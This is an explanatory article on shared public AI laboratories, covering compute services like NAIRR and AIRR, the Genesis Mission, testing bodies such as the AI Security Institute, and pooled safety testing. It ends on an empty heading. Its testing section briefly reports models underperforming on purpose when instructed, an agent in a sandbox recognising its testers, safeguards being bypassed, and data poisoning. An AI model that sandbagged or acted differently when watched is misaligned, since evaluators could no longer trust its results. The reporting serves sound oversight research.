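# Large shared AI research laboratories as public policy: the benefits and risks of concentrating computing power and testing capacity

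## What a shared AI laboratory is and the four forms it takes

A shared AI laboratory is a facility whose computer chips, AI models, staff or test equipment serve many users, or many member states, under common rules. Public money usually pays for it. The United States and the United Kingdom already run such facilities, and the European Union and Canada are paying for more. Some researchers want governments to build the most advanced AI systems together in one institution. The motive for sharing is mostly cost. Private companies hold most AI computing power, and university departments and small countries rarely own enough machines to experiment on a large model.

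### Training, running and testing a model

Nearly all current AI models are neural networks. Such a model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for any input. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

Training a model means repeatedly running huge quantities of data through it on a cluster of chips, measuring how far its outputs miss, and slightly adjusting its weights. This takes compute, the processing capacity used to train and run models, which people measure in chips, chip-hours or arithmetic operations. Larger models and more data require more compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 US executive order, revoked by the next administration, that told companies to report any training run above 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. No publicly known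 model had exceeded that threshold when the paper was written, but the compute used to train notable models was doubling about every six months. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached so far, and developing one takes very large clusters.

Producing one answer with a trained model takes far less computing power than training it did, but models produce so many answers that by 2024 most AI compute went to running them, according to Sastry and colleagues. Amazon's cloud business had earlier put the share at 90 percent of its own AI workload. So even if a public facility obtained a frontier model, it would still need a great many chips before thousands of researchers could use the model.

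An evaluation is a structured test of a model's abilities, behaviour or safeguards, and it mostly involves running the model. Testers give it hundreds or thousands of tasks, repeat them because the answers vary, and let it work for hours on long tasks. In some tests, they also retrain the model slightly to see whether that removes its safeguards. Testing normally takes much less compute than building the model. Testers who use the developer's interface may need few chips of their own, because the model runs on the developer's machines.

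Two users cannot have the same chip for the same hour, so a facility that shares chips needs an allocation process to decide who gets machine time, how much and for what. Model weights can be copied perfectly with almost no effort, so a facility that shares them has little need for rationing but needs strong security.

### Four forms and four choices

A shared computing service grants machine time to outside researchers and sets no research programme of its own. The US example is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation (NSF) leads. It works mainly as a broker. NSF counts more than 25 private-sector partners that contribute resources, and Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (2026) names Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft among them. A new operations centre in San Diego will run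 the portal through which users reach these resources. *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the centre's award is $35 million over five years. That would cover only a small part of the price of a supercomputer, and it pays instead for coordination, training and support.

Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) uses dedicated machines. The first were Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge, and the UK government's *AI Research Resource* now also lists Zenith, a newer machine in Cambridge. Researchers from universities and industry apply through one route and small companies through another. The University of Cambridge's *Access to Dawn* requires projects to take place in the UK and aim to benefit it. The UK government's *AIRR compute opportunity*, a call for science projects, offered allocations of up to 1,000,000 chip-hours, equivalent to running a thousand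 chips for about six weeks.

In a public laboratory with a research mission, the government picks the problems. The clearest example is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025 and assigned to the Department of Energy. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025) directs the department to combine its supercomputers, federal scientific datasets, AI agents and robotic laboratories into a single platform and train models for particular scientific fields on it. The energy secretary had 60 days to list at least 20 national challenges in areas such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors, and participating agencies must use the platform to work on the resulting list. Outsiders can join as partners after vetting. The Department of Energy (2025) aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.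 Genesis has no obvious place for a historian of medieval trade with a good idea for a language model, who could reasonably apply to NAIRR instead.

A testing body measures what AI models can do and how they fail. The UK government founded the best-known one in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and later renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). The United States, Japan and Canada also set up institutes. Testing bodies are short of skilled testers, good tests and permission to examine other organisations' models. Chatham House, the London policy institute, notes that the leading companies promised such access voluntarily, and doubts that the promises mean much without regulation.

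A joint frontier laboratory would be a public or international institution that trains frontier models itself. None has been built. *Building CERN for AI*, a blueprint from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes to gather top researchers, give them world-class resources and autonomy, and have them build AI systems that people can trust. Proposals for such a laboratory differ mainly on whether it should be exclusive, meaning the only body allowed to train the largest models, or non-exclusive, working alongside the companies.

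The four forms differ in what members pool, who owns it, who may use it, and whether anyone else loses the right to do the same work.

| Form | What it pools | Who owns it | Who may use it | Does it shut others out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing service (NAIRR, AIRR) | Chips, with some data, software and models | Governments, universities and partner companies | Outside researchers who apply; some small companies | No |
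| Public laboratory with a research mission (Genesis) | Supercomputers, federal data, scientific models, laboratory staff and equipment | Mainly the national government | Government laboratories and agencies; vetted partners | No |
| Testing body (AISI) | Testers, evaluations, negotiated access to companies' models | The national government; companies keep their models | Its own staff and chosen partners | No |
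| Joint frontier laboratory (proposed) | Chips, research staff and the weights of its own models | Member states, perhaps with companies | Varies by proposal | Yes if exclusive, no if non-exclusive |

Real institutions can combine these forms. NAIRR's operations centre describes its work as aligned with Genesis, and a joint frontier laboratory would presumably test its own models. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) expected a body that develops or distributes frontier AI to do safety research too. The forms are still worth distinguishing because the arguments for each are different.

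The complaint that university researchers cannot afford chips supports creating a computing service. It does not support creating a testing body, which provides no computing time, and it supports a joint frontier laboratory only if outsiders can use it, which the laboratory's security staff would have good reason to resist. The hope of slowing a race between AI companies supports an exclusive joint laboratory, because that is the only one of the four forms that prevents anyone from training models, whereas a non-exclusive one could become another competitor.

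Objections to one form of laboratory, like the arguments for it, often apply poorly to the others. If governments cannot match the companies' spending, that is a grave problem for a laboratory that trains frontier models, but a much smaller one for a testing body, which examines models that others paid to train. Theft is a serious worry for any laboratory that stores frontier model weights, but a service whose users run modest experiments has less worth stealing.

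### One name for all four

Much of the public dispute confuses these forms, largely because they share the nickname "CERN for AI", after the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva that many states fund jointly. The essay *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, on the forum LessWrong, opposes the idea, arguing in part that its supporters want incompatible things. In a reply to a reader, drafted with the AI model Claude, the essayist cites a count by the Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, which found that 14 prominent proposals and 3 existing projects have used the label. It has meant, among other things, a public counterweight to the commercial laboratories, an international institute that tests models, a way to secure computing for European competitiveness, and a joint project to build frontier models.

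The CERN comparison is applied to very different projects. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency, records its use for the International Computing and AI Network, a decentralised scheme for pooling compute, data and talent that is close to the opposite of one big laboratory. Holger Hoos, an AI professor at Aachen, and Morten Irgens want a single pan-European research centre, and in CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026) they warn against diluting or repackaging the idea. Their warning is aimed at the European Commission, which uses the comparison for its own computing programmes. An opinion piece, Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words*, says that the Commission has built nothing of the kind. Both sides can be right in their own sense of the term, because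 the Commission is paying for shared computing, while its critics asked for a laboratory.

Some proposals fall between two forms without settling which they need. In *A CERN for AI-assisted science?*, the mathematician Dimitris Koukoulopoulos (2026) proposes publicly funded frontier AI for academics, with free basic access for every researcher and applications for larger projects. A computing service works in much the same way. But the paper's reasons go beyond a shortage of chips. Researchers' unpublished ideas pass through company systems, and the companies keep their strongest models for themselves and a few chosen collaborators. Chips alone would solve neither problem, because researchers would still lack a comparable model to run on them. Governments could train such a model, but the project would then be a joint frontier laboratory and cost far more. They could instead license a model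 from a company and stay dependent on it, or settle for one whose weights are already public. These routes differ greatly in their costs and risks.

### How the idea developed

The nickname started with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who in 2017 called for an international AI collaboration on CERN's scale, with open results, scientists from many disciplines and enough money for ambitious basic research. In a survey of European AI policy, Stix (2021) recorded the proposal's status as "unclear".

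Two open letters followed in 2018, both proposing something looser. The European Lab for Learning and Intelligent Systems (ELLIS) was meant to link Europe's scattered machine-learning centres into a cross-national laboratory with a common doctoral programme. The Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe (CLAIRE) covered the whole field of AI, put more weight on trustworthiness, and had over 1,900 supporters by the time of the survey. The main concern in both letters was that Europe was falling behind. Stix also reports that the two camps agreed to push jointly for shared infrastructure, including compute "at Google scale". In November 2018 the EU and about 25 countries set up a joint undertaking to buy supercomputers, with about €1 billion, but no laboratory on Marcus's model followed.

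By 2023 the discussion had shifted from competitiveness towards danger. Ho and ten colleagues at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities sorted the possible international institutions into four models, only two of which are laboratories. Their AI Safety Project would do research on the scale of CERN into making AI reliable and hard to misuse. It would have its own compute and engineers but borrow models from the companies. Their Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or develop advanced AI and spread access to it, following the example of Gavi, the partnership that supplies vaccines to poorer countries. The other two models would respond to AI risk without a laboratory. One was an expert panel like the one on climate change, and the other was an organisation to set standards and perhaps check that countries follow them. Ho and colleagues did not claim that this grouping was the best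 one.

It also mentioned a British taskforce as an exploratory effort that might do safety research or even develop frontier AI. The taskforce became AISI and took up testing.

Governments then began to open facilities. NAIRR's pilot started in January 2024 and was due to expire two years later, but it is now becoming permanent. Isambard-AI launched formally in July 2025, as part of a £1 billion plan to expand British public compute twentyfold in five years. Genesis followed that November. In August 2026 a new academic machine came fully into service at Buffalo, New York. University at Buffalo's *Empire AI Beta now fully online* (2026) calls it the most powerful academic research computer in the United States. Canada has committed C$2 billion over five years to domestic AI compute, and the EU has invited bids for up to seven very large computing sites, backed by up to €10 billion of public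 money. Nearly all of this spending goes to computing services or mission laboratories. No government has yet built a joint frontier laboratory, though Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, has called for a CERN for AI. Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the eleven-author paper of 2023, also favours a version of it, though he says in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that he is "not totally sure" it is the right overall plan.

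People now hold five competing positions on shared AI laboratories. Some want shared computing for researchers outside the AI companies, some give priority to pooled safety testing, and some want one joint laboratory at the frontier. Two other groups oppose the joint laboratory. One thinks that concentrating AI capability in one place is itself dangerous, and the other would rather put the effort into inspection and into capacity spread across many sites. They disagree about whether a public laboratory can keep up with the companies' computing, what the existing facilities have delivered and to whom, and who would govern a large shared laboratory and how.

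## The case for shared computing for researchers outside the companies

Supporters of shared computing argue that large AI experiments need more chips than universities can buy. They say that researchers who cannot run these experiments tend to choose questions that companies have made cheap to study, and that fewer people outside the companies can check what the companies claim. In their view, a government can provide some of the missing computing at a tolerable price, because one shared machine sits idle less often than many small ones. In 2019, Fei-Fei Li and John Etchemendy, who directed Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), were among the first to ask the US government for such a service, according to Stanford HAI's *National AI Research Resource*.

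### What a university can run

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions. The typical respondent could use four AI chips for days at a time, and 85 percent had no budget for renting more from a cloud company. Two-thirds rated their university's cluster at three out of five or lower. The team recruited this small sample through social media and word of mouth, which may have attracted the most dissatisfied researchers. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 5,889 papers on large general-purpose models from eight leading conferences. Only about one in six disclosed how many chips it had used, and the median among those was also four.

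Pythia-1B is an open language model with a billion weights, which is tiny by commercial standards. Its makers trained it on 64 chips in three days. Khandelwal and colleagues used short timed runs to estimate that four A100s, data-centre chips that cost about $19,000 each at the time, could do the same in 18 days with well-tuned software. A version with 6.9 billion weights would take the same four chips 170 days. Testing whether a change in the training data matters requires at least two training runs, one with the change and one without.

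A few universities do far better. Harvard's Kempner Institute has about 1,100 chips, one of the strongest clusters in academia, and gives its own affiliates priority. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Weighs $25 Million Investment to Double University-Wide AI Computing Capacity* (2026) describes a plan for a cluster of similar size that the whole university could use, at roughly $23,000 a chip. Few computing departments could consider spending $25 million on a cluster. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that annual research spending at the 90th percentile of American doctoral computing departments rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in the latest year, while spending at the 25th percentile barely changed. Even at the 90th percentile, Harvard's cluster would take more than half of a year's research spending.

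*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that companies owned about 80 percent of total AI supercomputer performance in 2025, up from under 40 percent in 2019, while the share belonging to governments and universities fell from about 60 percent to 15 percent. These figures overstate the gap in access for researchers with a cloud budget, who can rent time on some of the companies' machines.

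### What the gap does to research

Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, called this the "compute divide" and tried to measure its effect on who publishes, using 171,394 papers from 57 computer-science conferences. In 2012 a neural network trained on graphics chips unexpectedly won an image-recognition contest, and AI research turned rapidly to that method, known as deep learning. Other branches of computing changed much less, so they used conferences in those branches to estimate how many papers each group would have published at AI conferences without this shift. The largest technology companies published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference than estimated, and universities in the world's top 50 published 40 more. Universities ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer, and those ranked 301 to 500 published five fewer.

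The comparison is good evidence that deep learning favoured rich institutions, but weaker evidence that chips were the reason, since the companies also had better data and could hire professors away. Ahmed and Wahed's evidence about chips comes from the words used in the papers, and they claim only that computing explains part of the divergence.

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined the quarter of 650 notable models that used the most computing for their time. Academic laboratories built about 65 percent of these in the early 2010s and about 10 percent in the early 2020s. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists 95 notable models from 2025, of which companies built 87, companies and universities together built five, and academia alone built one. Epoch AI, the research group behind that list, picks the models by hand, partly for setting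 performance records. Developers with the most chips have an advantage in setting those records, and most academic work never aimed to set them.

Universities adapted by studying models that companies released for free. Google released the language model BERT in 2018, and Besiroglu and colleagues found that the number of papers on BERT and its relatives at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. This work was useful and cheap, but a company had chosen what researchers studied. Researchers also cannot test the choices that went into a model's training if they have only the finished model. For example, researchers at first credited the success of CLIP, a 2021 model that links images with text, to the way its training contrasted matching pairs with mismatched ones. According to Khandelwal and colleagues, it took three years for controlled experiments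 to show that this feature had received too much credit. By then, they say, the field had arguably settled on the method too soon.

Academic AI research is still active. Academics led about 4,850 of the papers on large models that Hao and colleagues examined, and company researchers led about 1,400. The number of chips used for a paper was only modestly related to its citation count, although total processing power was more strongly related. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) draws the conclusion in its title from papers at leading language-processing conferences. Plenty of good research needs only a few chips, and advocates of public computing overstate their case if they suggest otherwise.

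Publication records don't include experiments that nobody attempted. The median could be four chips because four were enough, or because researchers limited their questions to fit the four they had. In a survey by Khandelwal and colleagues, most respondents said they would run more expensive experiments if they had the hardware. That suggests some researchers had limited their questions, but the evidence is weak because people rarely turn down free hardware.

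The loss of outside checking is probably the more serious worry. Besiroglu and colleagues examined 94 conference papers that introduced new models, and estimated that all-company teams were about 32 percentage points less likely than all-academic teams to publish their code. The sample is small, but the Stanford HAI index also found that code is often withheld, with developers releasing 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without the training code. An outsider who doubts a claim about how such a model acquired an ability has to train a comparable one, which takes chips. Chips are little help in checking claims about a finished model that the company keeps to itself. Nor does access to computing protect employees from being dismissed for criticism. Google reportedly dismissed an employee over a paper on the risks of large language models, a case Besiroglu and colleagues cite as a reason to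 want critics with tenure.

### Why one pooled machine can beat many small ones

Academic computing is scattered. *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026) counted 87 clusters at German universities and universities of applied sciences, ten of which serve only particular research groups. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that almost half of users in a survey for the British government ran their work on local or private clusters. The true share is probably higher, because the survey over-represented people who already use the national machines. Small machines tend to be overloaded at some times and idle at others, because a group may need its chips day and night before a deadline and hardly at all while it writes up the results.

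A made-up example shows what pooling could save. Suppose 25 departments each own an eight-chip machine that costs $200,000, lasts five years and is busy 30 percent of the time. The price is close to the one Khandelwal and colleagues give, and the 30 percent is an assumption. Each machine offers about 350,000 chip-hours over its life, but only about 105,000 are used, at a cost of $1.90 each.

On average, 7.5 of the 25 departments want a machine at any given moment. If their needs arise independently, then about 98 percent of the time no more than 12 want one, so 12 shared machines can do the same work with little waiting. The shared machines are busy about 62 percent of the time, and a useful chip-hour costs about 91 cents, less than half the cost without sharing.

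The saving depends heavily on the assumptions. If the departments already kept their machines busy 80 percent of the time, they would need about 23 shared machines, and pooling would save almost nothing. Their needs are also not fully independent, since researchers in the same field work to the same conference deadlines. One person in the Khandelwal survey complained that waits grew much longer near deadlines. The calculation also leaves out electricity, staff and the fast network that connects the machines, although a large facility may well provide these more cheaply than 25 departments could.

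There is little evidence on how much small machines sit idle. SHAREing's *Discussion with AI community on barrier to adopting large shared resources*, a task description from a British research-computing project, reports anecdotally that AI researchers tend to buy their own hardware, which then sits underused, or to look for cloud time. It also offers some guesses about why. A private machine starts a job at once, so a mistake shows up in minutes, whereas a shared machine usually puts the job in a queue. One of the Khandelwal respondents reported queues of up to two or three days, and the time a doctoral student loses that way could easily be worth more than the chips. A pooled machine that runs nearly full is cheap per chip-hour partly because its users wait, but if it is too small, they leave. Times Higher Education's *Access to supercomputers under more pressure as AI boosts demand* (2026)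 reports that overstretched Australian supercomputers are pushing academics towards private facilities that may not suit them.

The better argument for pooling is that it lets researchers run larger jobs. In the example, one department could borrow all 96 chips for a few days, where before it could never use more than eight. In the Khandelwal survey, 41 percent of respondents had no way to run a job across several machines. Even so, a shared machine does not bring academics close to the frontier. The largest model of its type that Besiroglu and colleagues found from an academically led team was ProtT5-XXL, a protein model that used supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. It took less than 1 percent of the computing used for the largest company model.

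Pooling computing power does not guarantee that poorer universities benefit. Allen and Taufer report that researchers at the most research-intensive American universities used roughly three-quarters of the computing time on shared national machines between 2014 and 2023. Applying for large amounts of computing time takes staff and time, and richer universities have more of both. But this group has at least 146 members, so it probably includes some of the universities that Ahmed and Wahed found were falling behind.

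### The dependence objection

Some of the people most worried about corporate control of AI oppose shared computing for researchers. *Democratize AI?* (2021), by the AI Now Institute and Data & Society, urged the federal task force then designing NAIRR to recommend against shared computing infrastructure altogether. It argued that for years to come only the large technology companies could supply computing on the necessary scale, so the government would have to rent it from them. Public money would then flow to the companies whose power the programme was meant to offset. Researchers would also work inside those companies' software, which shapes how people do AI research, and regulators would find the companies harder to restrain.

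AI Now Institute and Data & Society could cite one of NAIRR's own champions, Etchemendy, who had told the journal *Science* that building a supercomputer centre would be "a huge mistake" because it would be obsolete within a few years. The two institutes wanted the money to go instead to scholarships for under-represented students and to critical research on AI, including work in law, anthropology and history that needs no large computers. Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024) reports that Sarah Myers West, AI Now's co-executive director, was still sceptical after NAIRR's pilot began.

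Critics were partly right about NAIRR. It relies heavily on resources from private partners, and NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) bars the operations centre from using its award to buy or run the hardware for users' research. Because the partners donate these resources, the complaint about public money does not apply well to the pilot. The complaint about dependence applies better, since the partners can stop donating. But NAIRR also uses federally funded machines, and the claim that no government could build its own capacity in the short or medium term has proved wrong, since Britain did so with Isambard-AI and Dawn.

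A government that owns a machine still depends on whoever makes the chips. Nvidia makes all ten of the chip types that appear most often in the papers Hao and colleagues studied, and using them requires Nvidia's own software.

Other critics of the technology companies accept much of the diagnosis and treat the problem as one of design. Davies and Vipra (2025), in *Computing Commons*, a study for Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, drew on interviews with more than 20 policymakers and experts. They advise governments to keep industry lobbyists away from computing strategy, to consider attaching conditions to the use of public machines, and to act against market concentration at the same time. Shearer and Davies (2026), in *Code Dependency*, suggest that the state could ask for an ownership stake, or the open release of a model, in return for its help. They would also favour small organisations,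 independent researchers and non-profits when allocating machine time. Brookings' *How the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource can pilot inclusive AI* makes a more modest short-term proposal, to give more people access to the machines that universities, regional centres and national laboratories already have.

Conditions on public computing only work on users who lack a better offer. A start-up with investors can go to a commercial cloud if the public terms are too demanding, but a doctoral student usually cannot. On balance, the objection is strong against a service that consists mainly of company credits and much weaker against one that owns its machines. The institutes' alternative of funding law and anthropology would pay for valuable criticism of AI, but it would not let anyone rerun the CLIP experiments.

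### Machines, credits and models

A government can give researchers time on a machine it owns, credits to spend with a cloud company, or access to a model that a company has already trained. These options allow different kinds of research.

| Research task | Publicly owned machine | Cloud credits | Access to a company's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train models from scratch to test one ingredient | Yes, up to the machine's size | Yes, until the credits run out | No |
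| Retrain or dissect a model with public weights | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Test how a closed commercial model behaves | No | No | Yes |
| Study the inside of a closed model | No | No | Only if the company allows unusually deep access |
| Keep a project going for several years | Yes, while the machine lasts | Only with repeated grants | Only while the company keeps the model available |

Owning hardware is cheapest for steady work. Khandelwal and colleagues put the price of an eight-chip machine at under $200,000, compared with about $650,000 to reserve an equivalent from Amazon for five years. If a renter could pay that rate for only the hours used, owning would be cheaper above roughly 30 percent use, before counting electricity and staff. For the departments in the example above, the two options would cost nearly the same.

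Cloud credits suit short bursts of computing. Repeating the original Pythia-1B training run takes 64 A100 chips for three days, or about 4,600 chip-hours. That costs about $8,500 at Amazon's reserved rate, and probably more for a short rental, while buying the chips would have cost $1.2 million.

As Etchemendy argued, credits also give researchers access to newer chips as they appear. Public machines do age, though perhaps less quickly than he feared. In the world supercomputer rankings that Salmon cites, Isambard-AI slipped from 11th to 15th place in a year, and Dawn from 92nd to 117th. The British government is seeking cloud capacity to add to AIRR's existing machines, partly so that users can reach the latest hardware, according to a notice on Find a Tender, its procurement site. But no machine remains once credits are used, and Davies and Vipra warn that vouchers can end up simply subsidising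 the dominant companies.

Access to company models costs the public least but makes researchers most dependent on the companies. Companies already sell this access to anyone, usually through an online interface that takes questions and returns answers. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, 45 were released this way. Researchers can use such access to test a model for bias or for false statements about medicine, but they cannot explain the results because they see neither the weights nor the training data. The company can also alter or retire the model before anyone repeats the test.

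Besiroglu and colleagues favoured "structured access", in which a company lets approved researchers examine a model more closely under controls that protect its intellectual property. They thought the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) was well placed to write a standard protocol for this. The protocol would have to settle how closely researchers may look, how to keep access from going only to well-connected universities, and who is responsible for misuse.

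## The case for pooling safety testing

A safety researcher with permission to examine a model still needs a good test to run on it. The best tests take months to build and require specialists whom few organisations employ, and some must be run thousands of times. The central safety argument for shared laboratories is therefore that a few large ones could find dangers that scattered groups would miss. The strength of this argument depends on what its supporters mean by "scale".

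### Three meanings of scale

Large-scale testing can mean running the same kind of trial many times, which is necessary to catch rare failures because a model's answers vary. Once someone has written the test, repeating it takes money and computing time but little skill.

Safety testing can also require equipment and expertise that cost a great deal even if a tester uses them only once. To measure hacking ability, testers use a cyber range, a practice network of simulated computers that a model tries to break into. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has experts build its ranges, and an attack on one takes many steps in sequence. For tests in biology and chemistry, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each. People with doctorates or similar experience answered the questions first to set a human baseline.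 AISI also checked in a real laboratory whether some of the procedures that models wrote would work. In another study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible procedure for a virology task, compared with non-experts who had only the internet.

A university could do some of this, but a government body can more easily get advice from people with classified knowledge of how real attackers work, because it can ask its own security agencies. A university would also struggle to keep dangerous test material secret. AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse.

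Finally, some large-scale experiments involve training or modifying a model. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) points out that once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with the skill and the chips can retrain it and remove its safeguards. A model that behaves well in tests before release may therefore not continue to do so, which is why some tests include retraining. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that removing hazardous material from the training data of protein models with public weights was an effective and selective safeguard, but might not survive retraining. A year earlier, AISI worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in training data. They concluded that such attacks may be easier than people had believed.

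Experiments like these mostly need chips, so a shared computing service could host many of them. A dedicated laboratory is needed when the data or the resulting model is too dangerous for an ordinary university cluster.

### How many trials rule out a rare failure

Rare failures matter because people use popular models so often. If a model held 100 million conversations a day and failed badly in one of every 10,000, it would fail badly 10,000 times a day.

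If a tester runs n independent trials of a system whose true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. By convention, a tester who sees none rules out any failure rate that would produce that result less than 5 percent of the time. The highest rate not ruled out therefore satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so the highest rate not ruled out is p ≈ 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

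Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. A trial costs from well under a cent for a short question to hundreds of dollars for a long task. The table assumes $10 per trial.

| Clean trials | Highest failure rate not ruled out, at 95% confidence | Cost at $10 a trial |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | About 1 in 4 | $100 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | $3,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $30,000 |
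| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $300,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | $3 million |

If one failure occurs in 30,000 trials, the tester can exclude only failure rates above about 1 in 6,300. Excluding rates above 1 in 10,000 would then take about 47,000 trials in total, with only that one failure.

The $300,000 covers one behaviour in one model. Checking 20 behaviours in each of ten new models a year would cost $60 million, which is far more than a university department could afford but little compared with what governments already spend on public computing. AISI repeated most tasks in its Trends Report ten times per model. Ten repeats can be plenty for measuring how capable models are across many tasks, which was AISI's main aim, but they provide almost no information about rare failures.

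The calculation assumes that every trial is independent, and real trials usually aren't. Suppose the 30,000 trials consist of 300 situations, each repeated 100 times. If the situation alone determines whether the model fails, the tester has made only 300 observations and can exclude only failure rates above 1 in 100. The usual correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of repeats per situation and ρ measures, from 0 to 1, how alike the outcomes within a situation are. With m = 100 and ρ = 0.1, the 30,000 trials are equivalent to about 2,750 independent ones, which exclude failure rates above roughly 1 in 900. Writing new situations would help more than repeating old ones, and that takes expertise as well as machine time.

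Attackers also search for prompts until they find one that works, so a low failure rate on ordinary prompts is weak evidence that a system can withstand them. A better measure of safeguards is how much work a skilled attacker needs to get past them. The AI Security Institute found ways past the safeguards of every system it had tested by late 2025, but of two models released six months apart, one took its experts 40 times as much effort as the other.

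The hardest problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) described an experiment in which staff ran OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) on their own research platform. Despite their precautions, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. If a model can tell it is being tested, 30,000 clean trials would measure its behaviour in tests precisely but might not predict how it behaves elsewhere. AISI found that models could deliberately underperform when instructed to, though by late 2025 it had no evidence of them doing so uninstructed. Pooling could make this problem worse, because a model that learned to recognise the shared laboratory's platform would recognise most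 of the tests it faced.

### What pooling saves

Some testing costs arise once per test and others arise again for every model. Pooling mainly saves the costs that arise once.

Suppose five governments want the same behaviour tested in ten new models a year. Assume that building a good test costs $1 million, including the specialists' time, and that running it costs $300,000 per model, as calculated above.

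| Arrangement | Building tests | Running trials | Total | Times each model gets tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five bodies, each testing all ten models | $5m | $15m | $20m | 5 |
| Five bodies, each building a test and taking two models | $5m | $3m | $8m | 1 |
| One shared laboratory | $1m | $3m | $4m | 1 |
| Two laboratories, each building a test and testing all ten models | $2m | $6m | $8m | 2 |

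Most of the saving between the first row and the third comes from governments not repeating one another's trials. They could get that saving without a shared laboratory by dividing up the models and trusting each other's results. They could also split the trials for a single model, since five groups that each run 6,000 clean trials of the same test on the same version have 30,000 between them. The shared laboratory saves a further $4 million because it builds the test once. Under any of these arrangements, an eleventh model adds $300,000 for each body that tests it.

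If one government gives its test away, others can avoid even the cost of building it. AISI released Inspect, its testing software, for anyone to use in 2024, and has since published dozens of evaluations that run on it. If a test consists of ordinary software and harmless questions, copying it is cheaper than founding an institution. The argument for a shared laboratory is strongest where copying is impossible or unwise. Specialists cannot be copied, and published questions about dangerous biology could help people who want to cause harm or end up in the next model's training data.

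Better methods can also reduce the cost of trials. AISI has released a tool called optstop that stops repeating a task once the result is precise enough. But some tests need more computing. Testers normally cap how much computing an agent may use on a task, and AISI found that raising the cap changes how capable a model appears. A laboratory that wants to know what a well-funded attacker could do with a model therefore has to pay for long attempts.

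### The AI Safety Project

The most developed early plan for pooling on this scale is the AI Safety Project, a research body that Ho and colleagues outlined in 2023. They based it on CERN and on ITER, the international fusion experiment in France. The Project would borrow its models from AI companies and recruit leading researchers, including people who had never worked on AI safety. Its work would include evaluating models, developing training methods that make them more reliable, and developing rules for deploying them safely.

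Ho and colleagues' main economic argument is that safety research is a public good. When someone finds a way to make models safer, everyone benefits, including companies and countries that paid nothing, so each has reason to spend too little. A joint project would collect contributions from all of them. They expected a few governments worried about AI risk, such as the American and British ones, to start it with companies and civil society groups. Membership could widen later. The Project would publish its safety findings, while members might own or license other inventions with commercial value.

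Borrowing models would keep the Project far cheaper than a joint frontier laboratory but leave it dependent on the companies. Ho and colleagues seriously doubted whether companies would lend their models. A visiting researcher might copy the weights, use the model's outputs to imitate it, or learn enough about its design to rebuild it. Any of these could erase the company's lead and spread a dangerous technology. They suggested limiting membership, dividing up sensitive information and reviewing results before publication. They also observed that the access researchers need depends on their work. A tester can develop many evaluations by sending a model prompts and reading its answers. Researchers who want to understand the calculations inside a model need its weights, but an older, less sensitive model may be good enough.

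AISI's access to models for evaluation since then has been fairly encouraging. OpenAI let it test a new model before release and with the safeguards against hacking switched off, which ordinary customers can't do. But the arrangement is voluntary, and it does not show that a company would give its newest weights to an institution with dozens of member states.

Ho and colleagues also worried that a large public project could draw safety researchers away from the companies where they have the most influence. These researchers may do their best work next to the people who build the models. Ho and colleagues proposed joint appointments as a remedy. Placing outside evaluators inside the companies is another way to keep testers close to the work. Ho and colleagues left open whether the Project would be the best way to make AI more reliable.

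### Zero Energy

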